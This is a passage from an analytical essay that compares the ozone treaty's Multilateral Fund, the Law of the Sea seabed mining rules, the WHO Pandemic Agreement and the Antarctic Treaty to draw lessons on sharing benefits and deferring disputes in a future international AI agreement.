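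In 1989 China proposed a fund, paid for entirely by industrialised countries, that would supply CFC substitutes "free of charge". India was more worried about technology. It made its own CFCs and did not want to depend on foreign companies for replacements, a dependence some Indians called green imperialism. India wanted the technology handed over outright, but the companies that owned it objected because of their patents. The United States initially opposed any fund, fearing that poor countries would demand the same in every later environmental treaty.

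In London in June 1990, about 15 months after China made its proposal, the members created the Multilateral Fund and agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000 instead of halving their use. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) contains the terms.

The fund would meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs the treaty imposed on a country. Suppose a factory planned to spend $1 million on a new production line, and a line without CFCs cost $1.4 million but saved $100,000 in running costs. The fund would pay the net extra cost of $300,000. It could also pay for retraining, for closing plants early, and for patents and royalties. Covering patents and royalties partly met India's demand, since the fund could buy technology that companies would not give away. Members promised only to take "every practicable step" to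 transfer substitutes on fair terms.

Seven donor countries and seven recipients would run the fund through an executive committee. If they could not reach consensus, a decision would need two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither group could outvote the other. According to a brochure from CETESB (2014), the environmental agency of São Paulo state, the committee had never needed to vote.

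The fund began with $160 million for three years, and members could add up to $80 million as more countries joined. Britain pledged at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers signed up. China and India could therefore see roughly what their membership was worth to the donors. At the end of the meeting, both delegations said they would recommend the new text to their governments. China ratified it in June 1991 and India joined in 1992.

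The amended treaty also states that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" whether rich countries deliver the money and technology. This gives recipients a remedy that non-nuclear states never obtained under the NPT.

| | NPT | Ozone treaty after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount promised | None | All agreed extra costs, with $160 million to start |
| Timing | No deadline | Three-year budgets |
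| Control of the benefits | Mostly the supplying countries | Donors and recipients equally |
| If the benefits do not arrive | Members can complain at reviews | A country can report that it cannot comply, and members suspend action against it until they have met |

The order of events partly supports those who would postpone questions of fairness. The original treaty took effect in 1989 with only a vague promise of aid, and rich countries began their cuts before the aid was settled. Postponing the money did China and India little harm because they could stay outside the treaty, and every new factory made their cooperation more valuable. If countries without frontier AI are losing leverage, the same delay would harm them much more.

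### Paying for each year's cuts

At first the fund paid for individual projects, so a government could claim money for converting one factory while it opened another. In 1996 China applied for a grant to convert a plant that made halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, while building more halon plants. DeSombre considers this contrary to the spirit of the rules but not the letter. That year China's production of ozone-destroying chemicals was 94% above its own voluntary target.

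Recipients had reason to distrust the donors too. In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Chinese officials feared that rich countries would stop paying if they lost interest. Zhao and Ortolano cite experts who thought contributions had slowed once developing countries had ratified. A single reward for signing would have given donors no assurance of the cuts and recipients no assurance of further help.

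The committee refused to pay for converting plants built after August 1995 and required countries to show that their total use of a chemical was falling. It then began to fund whole industries. Starting with halons in 1998, China received money each year as long as it met that year's target for the industry. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* credits this approach with closing major loopholes and finds it far more effective than paying for separate projects. By 1999 China had met the treaty's first binding limits, a freeze on CFCs due that year and one on halons due in 2002.

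Paying in step with compliance reduces the commitment problem by dividing one large promise into many small ones. In 2013, for example, the committee agreed to give China up to $385 million to stop making HCFCs by 2030, as ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013) reported. HCFCs replaced many CFCs and do less damage to the ozone layer. Spread evenly over 17 years, the money would come to about $23 million a year. China could stop cutting production if the donors stopped paying, and it would lose the next payment if it missed a target. Neither side would have to trust the other with much more than a year's instalment. In Moorhouse's even split of power, by contrast, the winner would owe the loser 5,000 units all at once, and the loser would have nothing left to withhold if the winner didn't pay.

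The money also gave part of the Chinese government a reason to want compliance. The environmental agency had competed with stronger ministries to run the programme, and its ozone office gained equipment, foreign training and control over grants. By 1999 the office employed more than 40 people, while the whole agency employed only about 200.

### Members, money and ozone

The treaty began with 46 ratifications and achieved universal ratification in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that seventeen countries joined in the year after the London meeting.

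By 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund's projects have eliminated the production and consumption of about 510,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. The fund has approved $4.49 billion in grants, or about $8.80 per weighted kilogram. The true cost per kilogram is somewhat lower, because part of the money went to projects on HFCs, which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone.

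Developing countries have now phased out CFCs, halons and several other chemicals, and should finish phasing out HCFCs by 2030. The campaign group EIA (2025) found them ahead of the required HCFC cuts. Worldwide, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The 2022 scientific assessment expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

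There have been failures. Slides by Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman cite measurements published in 2019 that showed rising emissions of one CFC from China, years after the treaty's deadline for ending production. The early grants also fell far short of what some recipients expected. In 1997, *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, by the Indian nonprofit Development Alternatives, put the cost of India's phase-out at $1.6 billion, but the fund had approved only $24 million for India in four years. The promise was to meet all "agreed" costs, so the committee could reject claims it thought excessive.

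### Whether sanctions and substitutes mattered more

Some people give more credit to the trade restrictions. The economist Scott Barrett and others called in 2024 for narrow climate agreements also enforced through trade restrictions, according to Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett*. DeSombre thinks the restrictions worked on countries that had to import CFCs, but could not have brought China and India into the treaty, because they made their own CFCs and might have formed a rival trading bloc outside it.

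This probably understates the pressure on China. Zhao and Ortolano report that it imported 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991, and treaty members were due to stop selling CFCs to non-members in 1993. Its refrigerator exports were also at risk. China and India both joined shortly before the restrictions would have hurt them most, so the dates alone don't show how much of the effect came from the sanctions and how much from the fund. But China had known about the trade rules since 1987 and still held out for aid. Pfluger concludes that the payments were the main reason both countries joined, and that the threat of sanctions helped persuade India.

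The two measures also reinforced each other. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Punishing a poor country for refusing a treaty it cannot afford looks unfair, so other members may hesitate to do it. Refusal is harder to defend once the fund offers to cover the extra cost.

Substitutes for CFCs help explain the speed of the phase-out more than which countries joined the treaty. They were not ready when governments negotiated it. DuPont, the leading American producer, had abandoned its research on substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed it only in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Many substitutes later cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. Companies developed them because the treaty guaranteed that there would be customers. An American tax also roughly tripled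 the price of many of the old chemicals by the mid-1990s. American industries then found that they could switch faster and more cheaply than they had predicted. Without affordable substitutes, the fund would have needed much more money, and donors might have refused to provide it.

### A small bill and a lasting threat

The United States initially owed only $13.3 million a year, about five cents per American, when its goods and services involving CFCs were worth $28 billion a year. Some of the money also came back, because recipients spent much of it on equipment and expertise from companies in rich countries.

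The cost was also fairly easy to calculate. Engineers could price a new production line, and governments reported how many tonnes of each chemical they made. Compensating a country for giving up a frontier AI programme would be much harder, because nobody knows what the programme would have earned or how much power it would have brought.

Developing countries could still damage the ozone layer if the donors stopped paying. Their leverage grew during the ten-year grace period. As rich countries closed their factories, China's share of world halon production rose to 90%. In 1999 Malaysia indicated that it would have to delay its CFC phase-out unless the fund received more money. DeSombre worried at the time that large producers might demand ever higher payments or refuse to stop production.

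Paying countries to stop doing harm can also encourage them to do more of it first. The treaty froze each developing country's CFC use at its average for 1995–97, so a country that used more in those years got a higher limit. Such a country could also expect the fund to help pay for converting many of the factories it had built in the meantime. An AI agreement that paid governments to close their frontier programmes would give others a reason to start their own.

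The fund now also pays for cuts in HFCs, which members added to the treaty in 2016. Almost all members have met their first targets, and HFC production and consumption in developing countries have been falling since 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). An expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–29, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money and the rest was left over from earlier budgets. Earlier three-year budgets had averaged about $500 million, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023). Donors may have felt less pressure to be generous now that most ozone-destroying chemicals are gone, but they could also point to the large sums the fund had not yet spent.

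## The Law of the Sea and the Pandemic Agreement

Rich countries agreed quickly to the ozone fund, which was cheap, but agreement is harder when the countries that would pay dislike the terms. Almost every industrial country stayed out of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea for 12 years after its adoption in 1982 because of its rules on sharing minerals from the ocean floor. The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement of 2025 is still not open for signature because governments cannot agree on how to share vaccines. These two treaties are the best evidence that bundling questions of fairness into an agreement delays it.

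### Minerals that belong to everyone

Lumps of ore called nodules lie on parts of the deep ocean floor, far from any country's waters. They contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. In November 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, called for a new legal status for this seabed, and in 1970 the UN General Assembly declared it and its resources the "common heritage of mankind".

Governments accepted the phrase without agreeing on its meaning. *Perspectives on U.S. Policy Toward the Law of the Sea* (Buderi and Caron, 1985) collects the speeches from a symposium where two negotiators argued about it. The American negotiator Leigh Ratiner said his country had accepted the phrase only to get talks started, and only a treaty could define it. Alvaro de Soto of Peru, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries, thought the declaration already barred any state from taking the minerals for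 itself.

Developing countries first wanted an International Seabed Authority with the sole right to mine, but industrial countries refused. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, proposed a compromise in which companies would mine alongside the Enterprise, a mining business that the Authority would run for everyone. In return, industrial countries would help finance and equip the Enterprise.

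Part XI of the Convention turned this compromise into detailed rules. A company had to propose a site big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal value. The Authority would then choose one half to keep for the Enterprise or a developing country, which gave the company good reason to divide the site fairly. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine. If the Enterprise could not buy the technology it needed on the open market, companies with mining contracts had to sell it theirs on fair terms. Developing countries that wanted to mine could demand the same.

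The treaty also protected countries that mined these metals on land. For about 25 years, seabed mines could supply only an initial allowance plus 60% of the growth in world demand for nickel, and the Enterprise had first claim on part of that amount.

Finally, companies would pay the Authority, which would share the money among countries with particular regard for poor ones. Under one option, a company would pay 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that. A mine that sold $500 million of metal a year would at first pay $25 million, an average of about $170,000 for each of 150 countries. Because these sums are small, the argument was probably mostly about who would control the industry.

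### Why the United States refused

De Soto recalled that negotiators had nearly reached a final agreement in the summer of 1980. Ronald Reagan then won the presidency, and in March 1981 his administration began a review of the draft. James Malone, who represented Reagan at the talks, set out the American objections:

- Production limits would keep useful metals off the market.
- The Authority might refuse a contract to a qualified American company.
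- Companies would have to hand over valuable technology in what amounted to a forced sale.
- The United States had no guaranteed seat on the Authority's 36-member Council.
- A later conference could change the mining rules and bind the United States without its consent.

Ratiner added that the Soviet bloc did have three guaranteed seats. He also complained that American taxpayers would guarantee a quarter of the Enterprise's credit so that it could compete with American companies. He expected most of the world's manganese ore to come from South Africa and the Soviet Union after the 1990s. Steelmakers need manganese, so he thought it foolish to let countries that mined it on land help decide whether Americans could get it from the sea.

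The conference adopted the Convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. France, Canada and Japan voted for it, but most of industrial Western Europe abstained, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982). In his July statement refusing to sign (Reagan Library, 1982), Reagan said that the countries voting no or abstaining produced more than 60% of the world's output. He praised most of the treaty and objected only to the part on seabed mining. He admitted that demand did not yet justify mining and that nobody knew when it would.

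Governments were therefore fighting over profits that did not exist. They did not know what the nodules would be worth, which in theory should have helped, because parties behind a veil of ignorance have reason to insure each other. But they did know which countries had companies that could mine the nodules, so they had some idea who would gain. An American government negotiating over AI today is in much the same position.

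The negotiators had also linked the mining rules to rules on shipping, fishing and pollution. In de Soto's words, states had to "take the good with the bad". This works only if a country that rejects the package loses its benefits. Most governments were already following the Convention's rules on navigation and coastal waters, so American ships benefited from them anyway. In March 1983 Reagan claimed a 200-mile economic zone, as the Convention allows. Buderi thought the administration had refused to compromise partly because it expected to get the treaty's benefits without its burdens, and for navigation it largely did. The ozone treaty avoided this weakness by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

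### What developing countries gave up in 1994

The Convention took almost 11 years to get the 60 ratifications it needed. By then, only one developed industrial country had ratified it, as Kenya's delegate noted in the United Nations' *General Assembly Official Records, Forty-eighth Session, 100th Meeting* (1994). The Convention was due to take effect in November 1994, which would have left about 60 countries, nearly all of them developing, to run an Authority with no mines to supervise. Russia's delegate expected no commercial mining for at least another 15 years.

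In July 1994 the United Nations General Assembly voted 121 to 0, with 7 abstentions, to adopt the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*. The agreement rewrote the mining rules, and it overrides the Convention wherever the two conflict.

| | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | Members owe it nothing, and it must start with joint ventures |
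| Technology | Companies must sell it if the open market does not | Buyers seek it on commercial terms, and governments promise to cooperate |
| Production | Limits tied to demand for nickel | No limits, and no unfair subsidies |
| Payments by companies | Rates fixed in the treaty | Rates set later, in line with mining on land |
| American seat on the Council | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed if the United States joins |
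| Changes to the rules | A later conference could impose them | The Council must approve them first |

The new voting rules protected rich countries further. They divide the Council into groups called chambers, and a majority in any chamber can block an important decision. The chamber for large consumers of the metals has four members, so three countries can block the other 33. Developing countries have a chamber of their own and can block decisions too. But deadlock benefits companies when the Authority's experts recommend a mining plan, because the Council must then accept it unless two-thirds of the members vote against it, including a majority in every chamber.

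Developing countries knew what they were losing. Iran's delegate told the Assembly that the Enterprise could hardly become a real competitor without its funding and its share of nickel production. Cuba, which mines on land, regretted losing the protection of the old limits. Both still voted for the agreement because they wanted every country in the treaty, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Official Records, Forty-eighth Session, 101st Meeting* (1994). The agreement kept the principle of common heritage and the rule that a company must give up half its site.

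### Asking for too much, or waiting too long

The 1994 terms met most of the demands Reagan had made in 1982. Developing countries had held out for 12 years and gained little, which suggests they had asked for more than they had the leverage to get. They could deny a mining company undisputed legal title, which matters to anyone investing large sums, but they could not mine the nodules on their own or stop a powerful state from doing so. China and India had a much stronger position in the ozone talks because they could keep making CFCs.

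Waiting also hurt poorer countries, because the right to mine the seabed had lost much of its value in negotiations. Kenya's delegate explained that commercial mining was no longer expected until the next century and that economic thinking had changed in the meantime. Legal title to nodules that nobody wanted to mine gave these countries little to bargain with. The leverage objection predicts a different harm, in which rich countries start mining and no longer need everyone else's consent, but that had not happened.

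A faster deal might not have saved the original terms. If governments had signed in 1980, the US Senate would still have had to approve the treaty by a two-thirds majority. Ratiner believed Reagan was probably the first president with enough influence in the Senate to get such a treaty approved. The developing countries' main mistake was therefore to ask for too much, and in particular to treat a majority at the conference as a substitute for the consent of those who would pay. They settled the distributive question early and in detail, but the terms did not bind the United States, the country that mattered most.

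They also made their concessions before they got anything in return. Mexico's delegate warned that rewriting Part XI was "no guarantee" that the industrial countries would ratify the Convention, and said Mexico would not sign the new agreement until there were better signs of ratification. Most of the industrial countries joined over the next few years, and the agreement had 151 parties by 2024. But the United States, whose objections had done the most to shape the agreement, signed it and never ratified it.

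### American licences outside the treaty

A 1980 US law lets the government license companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up those licences, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, applied soon afterwards.

Others have followed. By June 2026, a second company had cleared an early hurdle with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). NOAA has since certified The Metals Company's application to explore, its first certification under the law since Trump took office. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, claiming that NOAA had not let the public see the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting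 of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The Metals Company expects a decision on both its exploration licence and its mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

A company that mines under an American permit does not have to pay the Authority or give up half of its site. In 1994 the Group of 77 insisted that countries could mine the common heritage only within the Convention. It can still make this argument, but the Authority has no power over a country that never joined. Treaty members still have some leverage, because they could refuse to recognise the company's title or to buy its metal. How much leverage they have depends on whether the company can find enough American customers.

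The weakened terms were meant for a time when a rich country wanted to mine, and they failed when one finally did. This supports the critics' worry about enforcement more than their case for settling distribution early, because developing countries had reached their settlement decades before.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

Poor countries have better leverage over vaccines, but only briefly. When a new disease appears, scientists need pathogen samples and the pathogen's genetic sequence to develop tests, treatments and vaccines. The country where the outbreak begins controls both at first. Once it publishes the sequence, a company can design a vaccine without that country's help.

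Indonesia used this leverage in 2007, when it stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu to WHO laboratories. It had learned that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Its protest led to a 2011 WHO arrangement under which makers of flu vaccines promise benefits in return for samples. No such arrangement covered coronaviruses when Covid-19 arrived, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccines.

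The Pandemic Agreement would extend the exchange to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Countries would quickly share samples and sequences. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least 10% of production, and the WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

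Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021. If every manufacturer had met the 20 percent target, the WHO would have had 2.2 billion doses to distribute that year, at least half of them free. COVAX, the main scheme for supplying poorer countries, did not deliver its billionth dose until January 2022. The timing matters as much as the number, because poor countries would get a share of each batch while rich ones were still vaccinating their own people.

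Talks on the agreement began in early 2022 and missed their first deadline, in May 2024. African governments and other developing countries wanted a guaranteed share of products and binding obligations on manufacturers. Several rich countries and the drug industry resisted fixed percentages, and wanted companies to share technology only on terms the companies had accepted. An earlier draft had made 20% a minimum, but the final text makes it a target and sets a minimum only for the 10% donation.

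### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

The WHO says its governing body, the World Health Assembly, adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. But governments had not agreed on how the exchange would work, so they left that to an annex and gave themselves until May 2026 to write it. The agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts the annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The Law of the Sea Convention needed the same number and took almost 11 years to get them.

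The Pandemic Agreement defers the terms of sharing, but rich countries cannot bring the rest of the treaty into force until they have settled those terms. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, countries gave up the bomb first and then waited for the nuclear powers to keep vague promises.

The negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), issued from Geneva and Brasília, urged governments to ensure that the world would "finish what it started". But after the September session, some delegations told the advocacy group Third World Network that there was no reason to rush. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reported that countries were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part.

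Developing countries generally want everyone who uses the samples or sequences to accept binding terms, and they want some benefits between pandemics as well. European governments care more about keeping genetic data open to researchers and avoiding obligations that might deter companies. Both sides can appeal to safety. Scientists work faster if they can download a sequence without signing a contract, but a government that expects nothing in return may be slower to upload it.

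That same month, one of the agreement's architects warned against delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou joined the leadership of the talks in November. Governments now aim to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

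The lock puts pressure only on governments that badly want the rest of the treaty. Many rich countries may not, because they already have some of what it offers. In June 2024 WHO members agreed to strengthen the International Health Regulations, the older rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks, and the changes took effect for most in September 2025. The United States rejected those changes and left the WHO in January 2026. As with seabed mining, the agreement lacks a country whose companies would be among its most important contributors.

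### What the delays cost

The dispute over seabed mining kept most industrial countries out of the Law of the Sea Convention for more than 12 years. Reagan objected to almost nothing else in the treaty, so the distributive terms caused the delay. The delay did little damage, because nobody was ready to mine and most countries followed the rules on navigation and coastal waters anyway. The main loss was the lack of a working tribunal and of any certainty that countries would keep following those rules.

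At least two years will have passed between the Pandemic Agreement's adoption and its opening for signature, and disputes over sharing also contributed to the missed 2024 deadline. This delay could do far more harm, because a pandemic might begin before the treaty takes effect. Likewise, an AI catastrophe might happen before a safety agreement takes effect. The table shows the probability of a disaster during a delay, assuming the yearly risk stays constant.

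| Yearly risk of disaster | During a 2-year delay | During a 12-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 22% |
| 5% | 10% | 46% |
| 10% | 19% | 72% |

These figures overstate the danger of waiting, since no treaty would prevent every disaster. But they still support a serious argument for postponing questions of fairness. Someone who thinks AI brings a 10% risk of catastrophe each year could accept a very unfair treaty to avoid a delay as long as the one over seabed mining.

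That argument depends on an agreement passing sooner without distributive terms, and it is doubtful that either treaty would have done so. In 1982 developing countries had a large majority at the conference and would not give up the basic principles of Part XI. They accepted a much weaker version only 12 years later, after they had changed their minds about what they could get.

A treaty needs two-thirds of the votes at the World Health Assembly. If all 194 members voted, 65 could block it. Africa has 54 members, so African countries would have needed only 11 allies to defeat an agreement to share samples for nothing in return. They did accept the new health regulations of 2024, which contain general commitments on fair access but no fixed share of vaccines. So governments were able to agree on some safety measures separately, a year before they adopted the Pandemic Agreement.

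They could not separate out the sharing of samples in the same way. Sharing samples is itself a safety measure, perhaps the most urgent one in the treaty, and it depends on the countries that are asking for vaccines. Dropping those countries' share of the vaccines from the agreement would have saved time only if they had then sent samples without getting anything in return, and Indonesia had already shown that a country might refuse.

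## The Antarctic Treaty and its freeze on territorial claims

In 1959, twelve governments that disagreed over who owned Antarctica agreed to a treaty that banned military activity on the continent and left the question of ownership open. Governments that later negotiated over the seabed, by contrast, spent years on who would profit from mining that had not yet begun. The Antarctic Treaty has been in force since 1961 and is the best historical case for deferral.

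### Seven claimants and two superpowers

Between 1908 and 1943, Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway claimed parts of Antarctica. Some relied on discovery, others on proximity or on administrative acts such as issuing postage stamps. Argentina and Chile traced their rights to a papal bull of 1493. Their claims overlapped with each other and with Britain's, while about 15% of the continent remained unclaimed, according to Waller's *Death of a Treaty* (1989).

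The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims. The US secretary of state had argued in 1924 that discovering land did not give a country title to it unless the country also settled there, and nobody lived permanently in Antarctica.

For a decade, governments tried and failed to settle the competing claims to Antarctica. Antigua and Barbuda's delegate later described these attempts in a speech printed in the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 42nd Meeting* (1983). In 1947 and 1953, Britain invited Argentina and Chile to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, but both thought their sovereignty too clear for anyone else to judge. The United States proposed joint rule or a trusteeship in 1948, and Walter Nash of New Zealand suggested a UN trusteeship in 1956. Chile preferred its own Escudero plan, which would freeze everyone's legal position.

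Scientists from twelve countries worked together in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme of 1957–58. The Soviet Union then refused to leave its stations, which made the question of territorial claims urgent. American military chiefs wanted to claim territory quickly and keep the Soviets out, but a paper in the US Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957* warned that an American claim might provoke a Soviet one. The United States instead proposed a freeze on claims, similar to the one Chile had suggested. *A ‘sort’ of self-denial*, a history of the decision, describes this as formalising "policy-making paralysis".

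Soviet diplomats at first resisted the draft article on claims. Australia's foreign minister, Richard Casey, changed their minds in March 1959, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Casey and the Antarctic Treaty negotiations*. The twelve governments signed the treaty that December.

This history supports deferral more directly than the seabed or pandemic talks do, because governments tried both settling and deferring the same dispute. Every attempt to decide who should own or govern Antarctica failed, but the agreement to defer the question succeeded.

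### What Article IV freezes

Article IV, as printed in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), neither accepts nor cancels any territorial claim. Countries that sign keep their existing claims and any grounds for future ones, and they can go on rejecting other countries' claims. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) notes that the United States and Russia still keep grounds for future claims. But while the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing anyone does can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim.

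The most important rule in Article IV is that nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim to territory. Without the treaty, if the Soviet Union had run a station in Australia's sector for 30 years, it might have argued that long occupation gave it title to the land. Australia would have had to protest, or try to remove the station, to protect its own claim. Under Article IV, Australia could let the Soviet scientists stay without putting its claim at risk.

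Other articles ban military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Every country with a vote may inspect or fly over any station at any time. The United States and the Soviet Union had never before agreed to on-site inspections of this kind. Unlike inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, these applied to the superpowers too.

The treaty also required little trust. Each country immediately got a demilitarised continent and freedom to do research anywhere on it, and could check that the others were complying. No country gave up anything in 1959 in return for a benefit promised for years later, so the commitment problem that threatens a US–China deal on AI hardly arose.

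The twelve founders have permanent votes. Countries that joined later may vote only while they carry out substantial research in Antarctica. Decisions need the consent of every voting member. Moorhouse was interested in the provision that let any voting member call a conference to review the treaty from 1991 onward, but none did so that year.

### The minerals convention

The 1959 treaty does not mention minerals. In the 1970s one estimate was that the western continental shelf held up to 45 billion barrels of oil, but deep water, ice and a short working season would have made drilling prohibitively expensive. Rothwell (1990), in *The Antarctic Treaty System*, writes that fear of unregulated mining led the members to negotiate rules. After six years of talks they adopted a minerals convention in June 1988.

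The negotiators had to divide control over mining without saying who owned the minerals. Under their design, a commission would have to agree by consensus before anyone could explore an area. A committee of four claimant states and six others would then set the terms for that area. Each project would need two-thirds of the committee's votes, including a majority of the claimants and a majority of the rest. Either group could therefore block a mine without anyone having to decide whether the claims were valid.

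The convention could take effect only if 16 countries ratified it, including both superpowers and all seven claimants. France withdrew its support in April 1989, and Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced in May that his country would not sign. Both countries objected to mining itself, not to how the convention divided control. The French explorer Jacques Cousteau had collected a million signatures against the convention.

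New Zealand's Chris Beeby, who had chaired the talks, thought the convention already amounted to a ban, because no area could open without general agreement. He dismissed the permanent wilderness reserve that Australia wanted as an "unachievable utopia". Nineteen countries signed the convention but none ratified it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*.

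The members' failure to agree on minerals did not endanger the treaty, because Article IV has no expiry date. The freeze stayed in place, and no claimant had lost anything by negotiating.

### The demand for a share

Countries outside the treaty had meanwhile asked for a share of any minerals. Malaysia raised the subject in 1982, at the signing of the Law of the Sea Convention. In the UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the Fiftieth Meeting* (1984), Malaysia's delegate rejected the idea that treaty members were acting as trustees for humanity. He argued that trustees could not appoint themselves and should not have "a material interest in the trust property". He also asked why being able to do polar research should entitle a country to decide about mining.

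Antigua and Barbuda proposed a new authority with members from every region. It would tax fishing, and eventually mining, to pay for protecting Antarctica and for loans and grants, with the easiest terms for poor countries. Australia's delegate replied on behalf of the treaty's voting members that any UN member could join the treaty, and that its 32 members included rich and poor countries and six of the world's seven most populous. But a country that joined without a research programme would get no vote.

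In 1986, the UN General Assembly called for "equitable sharing of the benefits" and a halt to the minerals talks until every country could take part (UN General Assembly, *Resolutions adopted on the reports of the First Committee*). The treaty members kept negotiating and adopted the convention in June 1988. That December, the Assembly declared by 100 votes to none, with six abstentions, that every country should have taken part (UN General Assembly, *Question of Antarctica*, 1988).

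Antigua's delegate had himself observed that every country able to join a scramble for Antarctica was already in the treaty. Countries outside it could win votes at the UN, but they could not mine Antarctica or stop others from doing so.

They did gain some openness. From 1983, treaty members without votes could attend the regular meetings as observers, and later the minerals talks. India, which had tried to bring Antarctica before the UN in the 1950s, joined the treaty in 1983 and soon had a vote. Brazil and China also had votes by 1988. All three countries could afford polar research, unlike Antigua.

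### The mining ban and 2048

The members adopted an environmental protocol in Madrid on 4 October 1991, after less than a year of negotiation. It prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research, and took effect in January 1998. In one sense this treats countries equally, since neither the United States nor Antigua earns anything from Antarctic minerals. But the protocol does not settle who would own the minerals if the ban ended, and it forbids any tribunal to rule on the claims. Countries can still fish in the surrounding ocean without paying the tax that Antigua proposed.

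The ban has no end date, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains, although many people believe it expires in 2048. From January 2048 any voting member can request a review conference, which would make the ban somewhat easier to change.

| | Before 2048 | At a review conference from 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to adopt a change | All voting members | A majority of members, including three-quarters of those that had votes in 1991 |
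| Ratifications needed | All voting members | Three-quarters of voting members, including all that had votes in 1991 |

By either route, the members could lift the ban only if they also had binding rules on mining that protected everyone's position under Article IV. Each country that had a vote in 1991 could still refuse to ratify.

The one way around such a refusal is to leave the protocol. Under Article 25 of the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), any member may leave with two years' notice if a conference adopts a change that has not taken effect within three years. The earliest such departure would be in 2053. No country could secure this right alone, because it would first need most of the others to vote for the change.

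### Why the freeze lasted

The freeze has probably lasted mainly because Antarctica has had little economic value. Waiting cost the claimants almost no income, and the treaty's members began to discuss minerals only when people thought there might be something worth extracting. Machines that could drill cheaply through ice would remove this protection. If only one country had them, it would have a much stronger reason than the others to end the mining ban.

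No country could seize the continent either. The claimants could not expel a superpower, and each superpower could answer the other's bases with its own. The freeze survived even the 1982 Falklands War between two claimants, Argentina and Britain, both of which took part in the minerals talks that began that year. Rivals could not restrain a country with a decisive strategic advantage in this way.

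Inspection would still reveal what that country was doing, but in 1959 it protected the superpowers because either could respond to what its inspectors found. A weak country that discovered an illegal base could publish photographs and protest, but could not make the stronger country leave.

Article IV would also remain in force on paper after a large shift in power, and it would still prevent a weak country's claim from lapsing through inaction. But the claim would be useful only to the extent that the strongest country respected the law.

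The arrangement is under some strain even without such a shift. The mining ban's exception for scientific research lets a country study mineral deposits it may later want to mine. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* warns that the ban is not immune to pressure, because the protocol provides for negotiating a mining agreement to replace it. The members have repeatedly reaffirmed the ban, most formally in a 2016 declaration, but they have been slower to accept financial obligations. In 2005 they agreed on rules about liability for environmental emergencies. The rules have yet to take effect because every country that had a vote at the time must accept them, and some have not.

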